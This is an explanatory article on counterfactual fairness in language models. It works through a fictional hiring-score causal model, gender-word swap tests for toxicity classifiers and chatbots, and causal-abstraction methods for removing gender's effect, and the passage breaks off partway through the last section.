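# Counterfactual fairness in language models: defining and removing the effect of gender on outputs

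## What counterfactual fairness requires

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for automated decisions about people. A decision meets it if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group, with everything that does not depend on group membership unchanged. For example, a female applicant must get the same decision she would have got had she been male. The criterion concerns protected attributes, which are characteristics such as gender or race that should not improperly influence how others treat a person. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for statistical predictors, such as those that price insurance or rank university applicants. Researchers have since applied it to language models.

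Employers already use software to screen job applications. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists typical inputs to such systems, including education, job experience, age, gender and address. The output is a decision or a score for how well the applicant suits the job. Suppose a model gives a woman 50 points, and she says that her gender changed the score. She is claiming that she would have scored differently had she been a man. Comparing her with a male applicant doesn't test this claim, because he will differ from her in other ways. Changing only the gender entry on her form isn't enough either, because her gender may also have affected other entries, such as her years of experience. Working out what her form would have contained had she been a man requires a model of what causes what.

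### A causal model of the score

A structural causal model has a set of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes, and background factors that nobody observes and that none of the model's variables influence. Draw an arrow to each variable from every variable in its equation, and the result is a causal graph. For the job applicant, let G be gender, with 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, let E be years of experience, and let U be the background factors:

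E = 4 + 2G + U

Score = 10E + 5G

The numbers are fictional. The 2 represents two extra years of experience that men gain from advantages earlier in their careers, and the 5 is a bonus that the scoring model gives to men. U covers everything else that made this applicant's experience longer or shorter than usual, and in this model it does not depend on gender. The graph has arrows from G to E, from E to the score, and from G directly to the score. G here means the applicant's own gender. Scholars dispute whether a person's gender can be a variable at all, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that modellers should state what they take such a category to be before they reason about changing it.

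An intervention, written do(E = 7), sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as replacing that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Changes then pass only forwards along the arrows, so do(E = 7) changes a woman's score to 70 but doesn't change her gender. By contrast, learning that one of these applicants has seven years of experience makes it more likely that the applicant is a man.

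A counterfactual about one person requires more than an intervention, because that person's background factors have to stay the same. Kusner and colleagues use a three-step procedure of abduction, action and prediction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step, abduction, is to infer the background factors from the evidence. The woman has E = 5 and G = 0, so 5 = 4 + 0 + U, and U = 1. The action step is to set G to 1. The prediction step is to recompute everything downstream with U still at 1. Her experience becomes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 years and her score becomes 70 + 5 = 75. She would have scored 25 points more as a man, so she is right if the model is correct.

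The evidence in this example determines a single value of U, which is rare. Usually it gives a probability distribution over U, and the remaining steps then produce a distribution of counterfactual scores.

### The definition

Write Ŷ for the output, X for everything observed about the person apart from gender, and Ŷ(G←g, U) for the output that follows when one sets gender to g and leaves the background factors at U. The output is counterfactually fair, in the definition of Kusner and colleagues, if for every possible output y and every other value g′ that gender can take,

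P( Ŷ(G←g, U) = y | X = x, G = g ) = P( Ŷ(G←g′, U) = y | X = x, G = g )

The left side is the probability of output y for a person with actual features x and gender g. The right side is the probability of the same output for the same person had their gender been g′. Both sides condition on the same x and g because we infer a person's background factors from their actual features and gender. For the applicant, the output is 50 with probability 1 on the left side and 75 with probability 1 on the right, so the equation fails.

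That shared condition makes counterfactual fairness a criterion about individuals. Comparing a woman and a man who both list seven years of experience doesn't test it. In the example, she has U = 3 and he has U = 1, so a counterfactually fair score may well differ between them. The average effect across a population doesn't test it either. If changing gender raised half the applicants' scores by 25 points and lowered the other half's by 25, the average effect would be zero even though gender changed every applicant's score.

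Counterfactual fairness requires the actual and counterfactual outputs to have the same distribution. Kusner and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the outputs must be identical with probability one, but they prefer the original. A predictor that added independent noise in each counterfactual would fail the stricter version even if the noise had nothing to do with gender. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, which makes the stricter version impractical for them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) loosens the requirement further for open-ended text. When only the demographic information in a prompt changes, the answers should keep the same distribution of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone, but their exact wording may differ.

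The formula does not require accuracy. An employer who gave every applicant 50 points would satisfy it, and so would a predictor that flips a coin, as Silva (2024) notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, describes it as a constraint within which the modeller can pursue any goal.

### What a fair score may use

Kusner and colleagues prove that an output is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that gender does not influence, either directly or through other variables. In the graph, these are the variables that no chain of arrows from G reaches. The condition is sufficient because the action step changes G, and that change spreads only along the arrows. Variables outside those chains keep their values, so an output computed only from them stays the same.

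Gender affects experience, so the employer cannot use experience without adjusting it. The employer can instead use U, which gender does not affect, and can calculate it from the form as E − 4 − 2G. A score of 10(4 + U), or 10E − 20G, gives the woman 50 points and would also give her 50 if she were a man. The score still uses her experience, but only as evidence about U.

All of this depends on the equations. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption. At level 1, the modeller uses only observed variables that the protected attribute does not influence. This requires little causal knowledge, but often no such variables exist. At level 2, the modeller posits a hidden variable, such as a student's knowledge, and infers it from the observed ones. At level 3, the modeller writes a full equation with an error term for each variable, as the scoring example does with U.

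They tried this on survey data covering 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, to predict first-year grades. They could not use level 1 because they believed that race and sex had affected every available feature. A predictor that used everything, including race and sex, had a root mean square error of 0.873. The error was 0.929 for the level 2 predictor and 0.918 for the level 3 predictor, so the loss of accuracy was modest. When they generated counterfactual students from their level 2 model, even the predictor that took sex as an input looked fair with respect to sex, because the fitted links from sex to grades and exam scores were very weak. A different fitted model could have made the same predictor look unfair.

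Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) point out in *Counterfactually Fair Representation* that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that discarding everything downstream of the attribute can waste useful information. They compute each person's counterfactual features and give the predictor a symmetric function of the real and counterfactual values, such as their average. The woman's five real years and seven counterfactual years average to six. If she had been a man, the two values would have swapped and the average would still be six. In this example the average is 5 + U, so it holds the same information as U. The employer needs the causal model to compute either one.

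### Why deleting the gender field is not enough

Withholding the applicant's gender from the model, an approach called fairness through unawareness, removes only part of the bias. In this example, the score becomes 10E. The woman still gets 50 but would get 70 as a man, so 20 of the 25 points of difference remain.

Retraining can make it worse. Suppose the employer fits a new model to the old scores using experience alone, with equal numbers of men and women and a variance of 1 for U. The best linear fit gives each year of experience 11.25 points, up from 10, because experience now also partly stands in for gender, which the model omits. The gap is then 22.5 points.

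Kusner and colleagues give an example where leaving out the protected attribute creates the unfairness. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer who predicts from car colour alone will overcharge them. If the insurer fits a linear model to both colour and race, the coefficients cancel the effect of race on colour and leave only the effect of aggressive driving. The −20G term in the fair hiring score cancels the effect of gender in the same way.

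We can see what deletion leaves behind by splitting the effect of gender into a direct and an indirect effect, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines. The total effect is the whole change in the output when gender changes, here 25 points. The direct effect is the part that bypasses a chosen intermediate variable, in this case experience. To find it, we change gender in the score equation but hold experience at the woman's actual five years. Her score rises from 50 to 50 + 5 = 55, so the direct effect is 5 points. The indirect effect is the part that passes through experience. To find it, we leave gender at 0 in the score equation but give her the seven years she would have had as a man. Her score is then 70, so the indirect effect is 20 points.

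The parts add up to 25 because the equations are linear. Suppose instead that men received a bonus of one point per year of experience, so that the score was 10E + G × E. As a man, the applicant would score 77, a total effect of 27. The direct effect would still be 5 and the indirect effect 20, which add up to only 25. The other 2 points come from gender and experience acting together, since a man would also earn the bonus for each of the two extra years. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change is from man to woman with experience held at seven years, which lowers the score from 77 to 70. Its direct effect is therefore −7, and the total effect is 20 − (−7) = 27.

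American courts have asked about the direct effect. In a 1996 ruling that Pearl quotes, the court asked whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same." An auditor who changes only the gender field on a form applies this test, and on the original score finds 5 points of gender's effect but misses 20. Swapping "he" for "she" in a text also misses part of the effect if the rest of the text reflects the person's gender. The following comparison shows four scoring rules for the applicant with five years of experience.

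| Scoring rule | Her score | Her score as a man | Total effect | Change when only the gender field changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10E + 5G | 50 | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| 10E | 50 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| 10E − 20G | 50 | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| 50 for everyone | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The rule 10E − 20G is counterfactually fair, but it fails the court's question because a man with the same experience gets 20 points fewer. The disagreement is over whether the score should undo the two-year gap in experience or may take it as a fact about the applicants, and no formula settles that. Someone who regards experience as a legitimate basis for hiring will count only the arrow from G to the score as the undesired effect, and the rule 10E removes that effect completely. Kusner and colleagues allow for this view with a path-dependent version of the definition, which applies only to the paths that the modeller considers unfair.

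Other critics worry that the criterion does too little for people who have overcome a disadvantage. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic imagine a law school applicant whose disability halves the hours she can study but who still earns ordinary grades. They argue that her counterfactual self would look like an average applicant without the disability, so a fair predictor would treat her as average. Silva replies that if the disability can only lower grades, then of two applicants with equal grades, the one with the disability would have had the higher grades without it. A predictor whose score rises with both real and counterfactual grades will therefore rank her at least as high as the other applicant. Similarly, the hiring rule 10E − 20G gives 70 points to a woman with seven years of experience and 50 to a man with the same experience.

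Silva takes a different objection more seriously. The obstacles that lowered an applicant's grades may still be there after admission, so a fair prediction can place her on a course where her real odds of graduating are worse. He responds that institutions should bear more of the burden of failure, for example by making it easier to transfer between programmes. That may be good policy, but in proposing it he concedes that a fair prediction can forecast outcomes poorly.

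### Equal rates across groups

A simpler standard, demographic parity, requires only that outputs have the same distribution among women as among men. Checking it does not require a causal model. The rule 10E − 20G satisfies demographic parity if U has the same distribution in both groups. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves, for its admissions example without hidden common causes, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity.

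Rosenblatt and Witter argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that the converse also holds, after a trivial modification. Their proof takes any predictor with equal rates, treats its output as the background factor, and builds a causal model around it. Silva objects that calling a number computed from the data a "background factor" does not make it one, and he constructs a counterexample that also applies to the hiring score. Suppose each applicant has two background values, one that applies if she is a woman and one that applies if she is a man, and both have the same distribution across the population. The woman's values are 1 and −1, respectively. The score 10E − 20G still gives equal rates, but as a man she would have had 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 years of experience and a score of 30, instead of her actual 50.

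No experiment can distinguish this world from the one with a single shared U, because nobody observes the same person's career both as a man and as a woman. Rosenblatt and Witter accept that equal rates are not enough once someone has specified the causal model, and their theorem depends on being free to choose that model. An auditor making claims about real applicants does not have that freedom, so Silva's argument is stronger.

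### Approximate counterfactual fairness

Exact equality is a lot to ask if the equations can't be fully tested. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) instead allows a tolerance, ε, for the gap between the actual and counterfactual outputs. If the causal model determines each counterfactual exactly, a predictor is approximately fair when the gap is at most ε for every person. If the counterfactuals are uncertain, the gap must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given what has been observed about that person. For example, a hiring score of 10E − 18G gives the woman 50 and her male counterpart 52, so it meets a tolerance of 2 points but not 1.

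The tolerance also lets a predictor satisfy several causal models at once. Suppose one expert accepts the equation E = 4 + 2G + U. Another thinks that being a man adds only one year of experience, and that the rest of the observed gap arises because the men who apply for this job happen to be more experienced. If the score is wE − kG, changing G from 0 to 1 changes it by 2w − k under the first expert's model and by w − k under the second's. Both changes are zero only if w and k are zero, in which case everyone gets the same score. Russell and colleagues point out that, in general, as plausible models accumulate, the only predictors that are exactly fair under all of them are constant ones.

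With a tolerance of ε, both gaps can stay within the limit if w is at most 2ε. A tolerance of 5 points allows the full 10 points per year of experience, with k = 15 and gaps of 5 and −5, while a tolerance of 1 point allows only 2 points per year. For a given tolerance, the more the experts disagree, the less weight a fair score can give to experience.

Russell and colleagues describe three ways experts can disagree. They may draw different arrows in the causal graph, split a variable differently into hidden causes and noise, or differ over which paths should carry the counterfactual change. For instance, a strict meritocrat might insist that a student's hours of study keep their actual value even if race affected them.

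Their training method adds a penalty to the usual prediction error. For each person and each candidate model, the penalty is the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance ε, or zero if it doesn't. They decided against averaging over the candidate models because an acceptable average can hide a large violation in one of them. On the law school data, with two candidate models, prediction error rose as the tolerance shrank. On records from Broward County, Florida, their classifiers for predicting which defendants would reoffend clearly beat a constant prediction even with a strict tolerance. As the tolerance grew, their accuracy approached that of an unconstrained classifier. Although the definition is supposed to hold for everyone, they required it for only 95 percent of individuals in these tests.

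A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected that the method "still requires a finite list of known candidate causal models" and so leaves the basic difficulty in place. Later work requires less prior knowledge. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) deals with cases in which the analyst knows only part of the graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) belongs to a line of research that Silva recommends, in which the analyst reports a range of possible counterfactual effects when the data are not enough to determine a single value.

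A result may be approximate because the counterfactual inputs are wrong, even when the causal graph is certain. If both experts agreed on the equations, an auditor who changed the gender field but left experience at five years would still be testing an applicant whom those equations do not produce. For text, auditors rarely have an equation for computing the right input. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) has a generative model write the counterfactuals, assuming that language models have learned enough causal knowledge from their training data. Auditors can check such inputs by counting how many violate known causal dependencies, but the reliability of this check depends on how complete and accurate the list of dependencies is.

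Even with the right graph and the right inputs, an adjustment can be too small. The rule 10E − 18G leaves 2 points of gender's effect in place, and more adjustment would remove them. Bad inputs make the remaining effect hard to see. An auditor who changes only the gender field will report no gender effect in the rule 10E, where 20 points remain, and a 20-point bias against men in 10E − 20G, where the total effect is zero.

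## Swapping gender words in the input

Researchers usually test language models for counterfactual fairness by editing the words in a text, because a sentence has no gender field to change. For example, they replace "she" with "he" in "She is a surgeon", run the model on both versions and compare the outputs. The two versions are a counterfactual pair, two inputs meant to differ only in the gender they express. The gender node G now stands for the gender signalled in the text, which need not be the gender of any real person.

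Swapping gender words requires rules for matching them. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) swap "he" with "she", "himself" with "herself" and "Mr" with "Ms" for their tests on online biographies. Because "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", they use software that labels parts of speech to choose between the two.

### A swap test for toxicity scores

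In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) turned word swaps into a test of counterfactual fairness for classifiers that estimate how likely an online comment is to be toxic. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. Their main examples concern sexual orientation and religion, but the method works the same way for gender.

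Let f(x) be the score for a text x, and let Φ(x) be the set of texts that result from swapping listed identity words in x. The classifier is counterfactually fair, up to a tolerance ε, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

This looks like the approximate version of the original definition, with a list of word substitutions in place of the causal model. Garg and colleagues measure how far a classifier falls short by averaging |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swaps for each comment, then over all comments. This average can be small even when some pairs exceed the tolerance.

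They trained classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tried three remedies:

- **Masking** replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder, so the classifier knows that a comment mentions a group but not which one.
- **Augmentation** adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data and gives each copy the label of its original.
- **A pairing penalty** adds λ·|g(x) − g(x′)| to the training objective for each comment and a randomly swapped copy. Here g is the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

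The table gives the average gaps on short non-toxic comments from another forum, for the 35 identity words used in training and for words left out. The last two columns give the scores for the example sentences.

| Training method | Gap, training words | Gap, unseen words | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
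| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Augmentation did little because it only trains the classifier to label both versions correctly, and their scores can differ widely while both fall on the correct side of the threshold. On a set of artificial non-toxic sentences, it widened the gap between scores from 0.180 to 0.226. The penalty, by contrast, acts directly on that gap. Masking closes the gap by construction, but it led the classifier to rate both example sentences as more toxic than not.

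None of the remedies worked well on words not seen in training. "Christian" was not on the training list, so the masked classifier gave "Some people are Christian" a score of 0.16 and "Some people are Jewish" 0.61. Masking also can't handle differences that involve several words. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where the word for the building still reveals the religion.

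### Pairs that should get different outputs

Some swaps change what a sentence means. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so a toxicity classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected these pairs to be rarer among non-toxic comments, so they trained one version of the classifier with the penalty applied only to those comments.

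This didn't protect the asymmetric pairs. On toxic comments, the average gap still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the penalty had made the classifier represent all the identity words in nearly the same way, and it used those representations for every comment. The classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals. The penalised classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the ordinary one had missed, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* raises the same problem for hate speech, where some rhetoric is hateful only when it concerns particular groups.

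Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that the compulsory military draft in the United States applies to men but not women. A model that gave a man and a woman the same answer about their draft obligations would pass the swap test but misinform one of them. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions to see whether the models could tell when groups call for different treatment, and found that existing methods for reducing bias may make models worse at this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out which differences matter. Asking models to identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results on four benchmarks.

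The effect of gender on an answer about the military draft is legitimate. The swap test cannot distinguish it from undesired effects, so someone has to remove such prompt pairs beforehand or specify how their outputs should differ.

### Comparing texts instead of scores

The effect of swapping a gender word is easy to measure in a toxicity classifier, which returns one number for each input. It is harder to measure in a language model that continues a prompt, because the model returns text, and usually a different text each time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, generate 1,000 continuations of each prompt, score the sentiment of each continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and compare the distributions of scores for the original and swapped prompts.

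Their measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the absolute difference between the shares of each prompt's continuations that score above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For example, a prompt with "he" might yield two continuations with scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and the same prompt with "she" might yield 0.4 and 0.8. The shares differ by one half for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, and are equal at all other thresholds. Those two ranges cover 0.4 of the scale, so the distance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In their definition, a model is counterfactually fair for sentiment if the distance is below ε for every swap.

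This measure compares distributions, so it is closer to the original definition than a comparison of two single answers. But it covers only sentiment, so a model that continued "he" with cheerful stories about engineers and "she" with equally cheerful stories about nurses would have a distance of zero.

The tests used ten sentence openings for each attribute. Some tests filled openings such as "My coworker, [name], is a" with 17 common male and 17 common female names, while others varied the occupation or the country. Huang and colleagues drew the names from several ethnic groups, so replacing one name with another can change a person's apparent ethnicity as well as gender.

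To reduce the bias, the researchers continued training two language models, one trained on Wikipedia articles and one on news, with an added penalty. Generating 1,000 continuations at every training step would take too much computation, so both versions of the penalty compare activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. One version penalises any difference between the activations for the original prompt and those for the swapped prompt. The other first passes both sets of activations through a small sentiment classifier and penalises only the difference between the classifier's outputs. This is meant to remove the difference in sentiment while preserving the model's other associations with the word.

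Both penalties reduced the sentiment gap, and stronger penalties usually reduced it further. In a check with human raters, the distance between continuations for "designer" and "accountant" fell from 0.333 to 0.056 under the sentiment penalty. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, but their continuations became less relevant to the prompt. At a penalty strength of 100, the share of the Wikipedia model's continuations that mentioned the name in question fell from 53.5 percent to 49.0 percent under the sentiment penalty and to 0.2 percent under the penalty on all activations.

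An even stronger penalty on all activations produced a model that gave almost the same text for a new sheriff and a new designer. In both texts, the person would be "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart", a phrase unrelated to either job. Such a model is fair only because it also ignores relevant differences between people, such as their jobs.

*COFT* (2026) masks identity words while the model generates text, so the model doesn't need retraining. For each new word, it runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the identity words masked. It compares the two runs to weaken the influence of those words, and picks the next word from a set of candidates computed from both runs.

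### Testing current chatbots

*Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) lists counterfactual fairness as one of four ways to evaluate large models through their prompts. Anyone can send two prompts and compare the answers, even though outsiders can't see the internals of most commercial models.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that organises this into something like a software test. The tester specifies the purpose of the prompt (such as asking a question or seeking a recommendation), any earlier conversation, the model and its settings, and the minimum similarity between two answers that counts as fair. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then writes the prompt pairs from 1,508 stereotypes, each consisting of a topic, a disadvantaged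 group and an advantaged group. A pair fails if the similarity of its answers is below the minimum.

Parziale and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, all now old and weak by the field's standards. With a threshold of 0.9, their failure rates on gender were 83, 95 and 92 percent, respectively. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the models are rarely counterfactually fair.

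The figures depend heavily on the similarity measure. Parziale and colleagues preferred latent semantic analysis, which compares texts using patterns in which words occur together, because it flagged the most violations. GPT-4o mini failed 75 percent of pairs across all types of bias by this measure, but at most 6 percent by a measure based on BERT, an older language model that represents the meaning of text as vectors. Nobody had established which pairs were truly unfair, so a higher count could equally mean more false alarms. The figures also depend on the threshold. In a later test with question-answering prompts, 71 percent of GPT-4o mini's pairs failed at a threshold of 0.9, but the median similarity was 0.825, so most would have passed at 0.8.

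Some prompts also call for different answers. In one pair, the first prompt is "How does emotional sensitivity affect the lived experiences of gay men?" and the second is the same question about straight men. A good answer to the first might discuss homophobia, but repeating that discussion in the second answer would be a mistake. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that different answers can both be appropriate and leave the final judgement to a human tester. The failure rates are therefore better read as counts of pairs worth inspecting than as rates of unfairness.

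### Separating gender from noise

Two answers may also differ because the model can respond differently to the same prompt. *Position* (2026) recommends sending paired prompts with the same random seed and the same settings for choosing words, so that random differences aren't mistaken for an effect of gender. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assess the urgency of emergency patients, measures this variation by running 500 cases twice with identical inputs through one of Google's Gemini models. It uses the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, but answers are not fully reproducible even then.

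*Compared to What?* (2026) proposes a more demanding baseline, the effect of a harmless paraphrase. It finds that swapping gender often changes answers no more than paraphrasing does. In one medical example, the model changed its answer in both cases. If swapping the patient's gender changes 12 answers in 100 and rewording the question changes 11, there is little reason to think the model is especially sensitive to gender.

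The repeated-prompt baseline shows whether the swap changed the distribution of outputs, which is what counterfactual fairness is about. The paraphrase baseline shows whether gender words matter more than other words. A model that is too sensitive to every change in wording could fail the first test and pass the second. Such a model isn't prejudiced in the usual sense, but it still violates the definition if the answer a patient gets depends on the word "female". The paraphrase test is therefore more useful for finding the cause of the problem than for ruling it out.

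### Letting a model write the pair

Some pairs in word lists differ in more than gender. The current list in *GKnow* (2026) matches "bachelor" with "spinster" and "wizard" with "witch", although the female word in each pair has much worse connotations. If a model's output is less warm for "spinster", the difference may come from the word's connotations rather than its gender.

Researchers increasingly ask a language model to rewrite the whole text instead. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) gave a model comments that mentioned a minority group and instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". The model could change several related words consistently and pick up indirect references that a word list would miss. The researchers rated the results for fluency, remaining references to the group, and whether they kept the original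 label and meaning. For comments about Islam, 62 percent of the model's rewrites were acceptable, compared with 84.5 percent for word substitution and 33 percent for deleting the words. On three other topics, rewriting and substitution did about equally well.

On average, the acceptable rewrites lowered the scores from a widely used toxicity classifier by 0.15, and the acceptable substitutions lowered them by 0.08. Fryer and colleagues suggest that substitution hides some of the bias because it replaces one religion with another, and the classifier may treat all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic. But the rewrites also change more than the substitutions do. In their opening example, a comment about headscarves and Muslim women becomes one about yarmulkes and Jewish men. The rewrite reads naturally, but it changes gender as well as religion, so a difference in score could come from either.

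A gender rewrite can sound unnatural or change more than the gender. The instructions in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) include an example pair in which "kinda girl" becomes "kinda masculine person", a phrase few people would write. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares letting the model choose its own replacement terms with making it use a fixed list, which gives the researchers more control. *FairFlow* (2024) checks rewrites automatically, using one model to score fluency and another to judge whether the gender has changed. A fluent rewrite that changed the person's job as well as their gender would pass both checks.

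### What a swap holds fixed

Every swap test assumes a causal graph, explicitly or implicitly. In this graph, gender (G) affects the listed gender words (W), and both W and the rest of the text (R) affect the output, but G does not affect R. R therefore takes the place of the background factors, and it is observed directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred. Under these assumptions, changing W while keeping R fixed gives the exact counterfactual. Garg and colleagues note that their method implies a simple causal model of this kind, and Huang and colleagues state that their graph represents the language model rather than the process that generated the data.

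This graph is reasonable for a sentence like "Some people are gay", because the sentence doesn't describe a particular person whose life could have gone differently. It also avoids the dispute over whether one can meaningfully change a person's gender, since the researcher changes only words. In a CV or biography, however, gender may have influenced the person's education, career and choice of words, so the true graph has an arrow from G to R. The swap then measures only the direct effect of gender and misses any effect that passes through the rest of the text, as with the gender field on the application form.

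Chen and colleagues show that a model trained on gender-swapped text can still recognise women's and men's occupations at different rates. They trained models to identify a person's occupation from a biography, using almost 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations. They measured how much more often the model recognised an occupation when the biography had female rather than male gender words, and compared this with the gap between real women's and real men's biographies. For BERT, training on swapped copies cut the typical swap gap from 1.5 percentage points to 0.1, but the gap between real women and men fell only from 7.5 points to 6.5.

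They also built a simple model that counts words, and set the weight of every listed gender word to zero. This made its swap gap exactly zero for every occupation, but for most occupations it still recognised one gender more often than the other. The two measures could even have opposite signs. With its original weights, the model recognised real female physicians 10.5 points more often than male ones, yet putting female words into the same biographies lowered recognition by half a point.

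The remaining gap doesn't prove that the models are unfair. Women and men in the same occupation may describe different work, and some of those differences may not result from the effect of gender on any individual. A swap test can't determine whether the gap is unfair, because it changes only the gender words and leaves the descriptions of work the same.

Holding R fixed can also produce descriptions of implausible people. One text in *FairFlow* describes a woman who won the Miss Ukraine-Earth and Miss Earth contests, and changing only the pronoun would give those titles to a man. *EQUITRIAGE* excludes pregnancy and complaints involving the prostate, testicles, ovaries or cervix from its pairs for this reason. The remaining pairs are medically plausible, but the comparison no longer covers patients with those conditions.

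## A causal graph with a gender node

Swapping words tests a language model using only its inputs and outputs. Researchers who can read and change a model's activations can also look for where it encodes gender and stop the rest of the computation from using that information. Zur's (2023) undergraduate thesis at Stanford University, *Causal Abstraction for Interpretable, Debiased, and Accessible Language Models*, argues that this can make a model counterfactually fair. Zur starts with a causal graph of the model's computation.

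### Zur's graph

The example is a sentiment model, which reads a sentence and returns a score for how much joy it expresses. The graph has four nodes:

- X is the sentence.
- S is the amount of joy the sentence expresses.
- G is the gender of the sentence's subject, either male or female.
- Y is the model's score.

The sentence X determines both S and G, the gender signalled in the text, so arrows run from X to each. Arrows also run from S and G to the model's output Y. "She feels happy" and "He feels happy" express the same joy, so a sentiment model should give them the same score. If the scores differ, the cause is the undesired effect of G on Y. The fair graph has no arrow from G to Y, so Y depends only on S. The practical task is to find the activations that encode G.

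The graph in Kusner and colleagues' original definition describes the world, with gender first and arrows leading from it to a person's other features, such as years of experience. In Zur's graph, the sentence comes first and determines the gender, so changing G leaves the sentence and its sentiment unchanged. There are no background factors to infer, because the sentence is the model's whole input. Zur compares the method to the three steps of abduction, action and prediction, but "abduction" here means finding where a network encodes gender, rather than inferring one person's background factors.

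Zur hopes that this will help with the common problem that counterfactual fairness needs a causal model and often nobody has one. A network is easier to study than a society because researchers can measure and change every activation exactly, but a graph of the network can't replace a graph of the world. Suppose a network scored job applicants by the rule 10E + 5G from the hiring example. Cutting the arrow from G to the score would remove only the direct effect, and the 20-point effect through experience would remain.

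### Testing the graph against a network

A small fictional network shows how researchers can check whether such a graph is correct. It turns each sentence into three activations and computes the score from them:

score = a₁ + a₂ + max(0, a₃ − a₂)

The first activation, a₁, is the joy in the sentence. The second, a₂, is 1 for a female subject and 2 for a male one. The third, a₃, is 0 for a female subject and 1 for a male one. The last term of the formula is a₃ − a₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Since a₃ is smaller than a₂ for every sentence, this term is always zero. The graph for this network therefore has Y = S + 1 when G is female and Y = S + 2 when G is male, where Y is the score and S is the joy.

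An alignment maps each node in the graph to the activations that encode it, and no two nodes may share activations. Here S maps to a₁ and G maps to a₂. In a real network, a concept may be spread over many activations, which the theory of alignments also covers.

Researchers test an alignment with interchange interventions. They run the network on one sentence, the base, but replace the activations aligned with G with those from another sentence, the source. They make the same replacement in the graph and compare the two outputs. The table shows this for "She is upset", with a joy of 1, and "He is delighted", with a joy of 8.

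| Run | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "She is upset" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Source: "He is delighted" | 8 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Base with a₂ from the source | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Base with a₃ from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The graph takes the joy from the base and the gender from the source, so it predicts a score of 1 + 2 = 3. Replacing a₂ gives that score, but replacing a₃ doesn't, even though anyone could read the subject's gender from a₃ without error. Zur similarly worries that probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's activations, can find information that the network never uses.

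Write H for the graph, N for the network and Π(G) for the activations aligned with G. The graph is a causal abstraction of the network, as far as G is concerned, if for every base b and every source s

H(b, with G taken from s) = N(b, with Π(G) taken from s)

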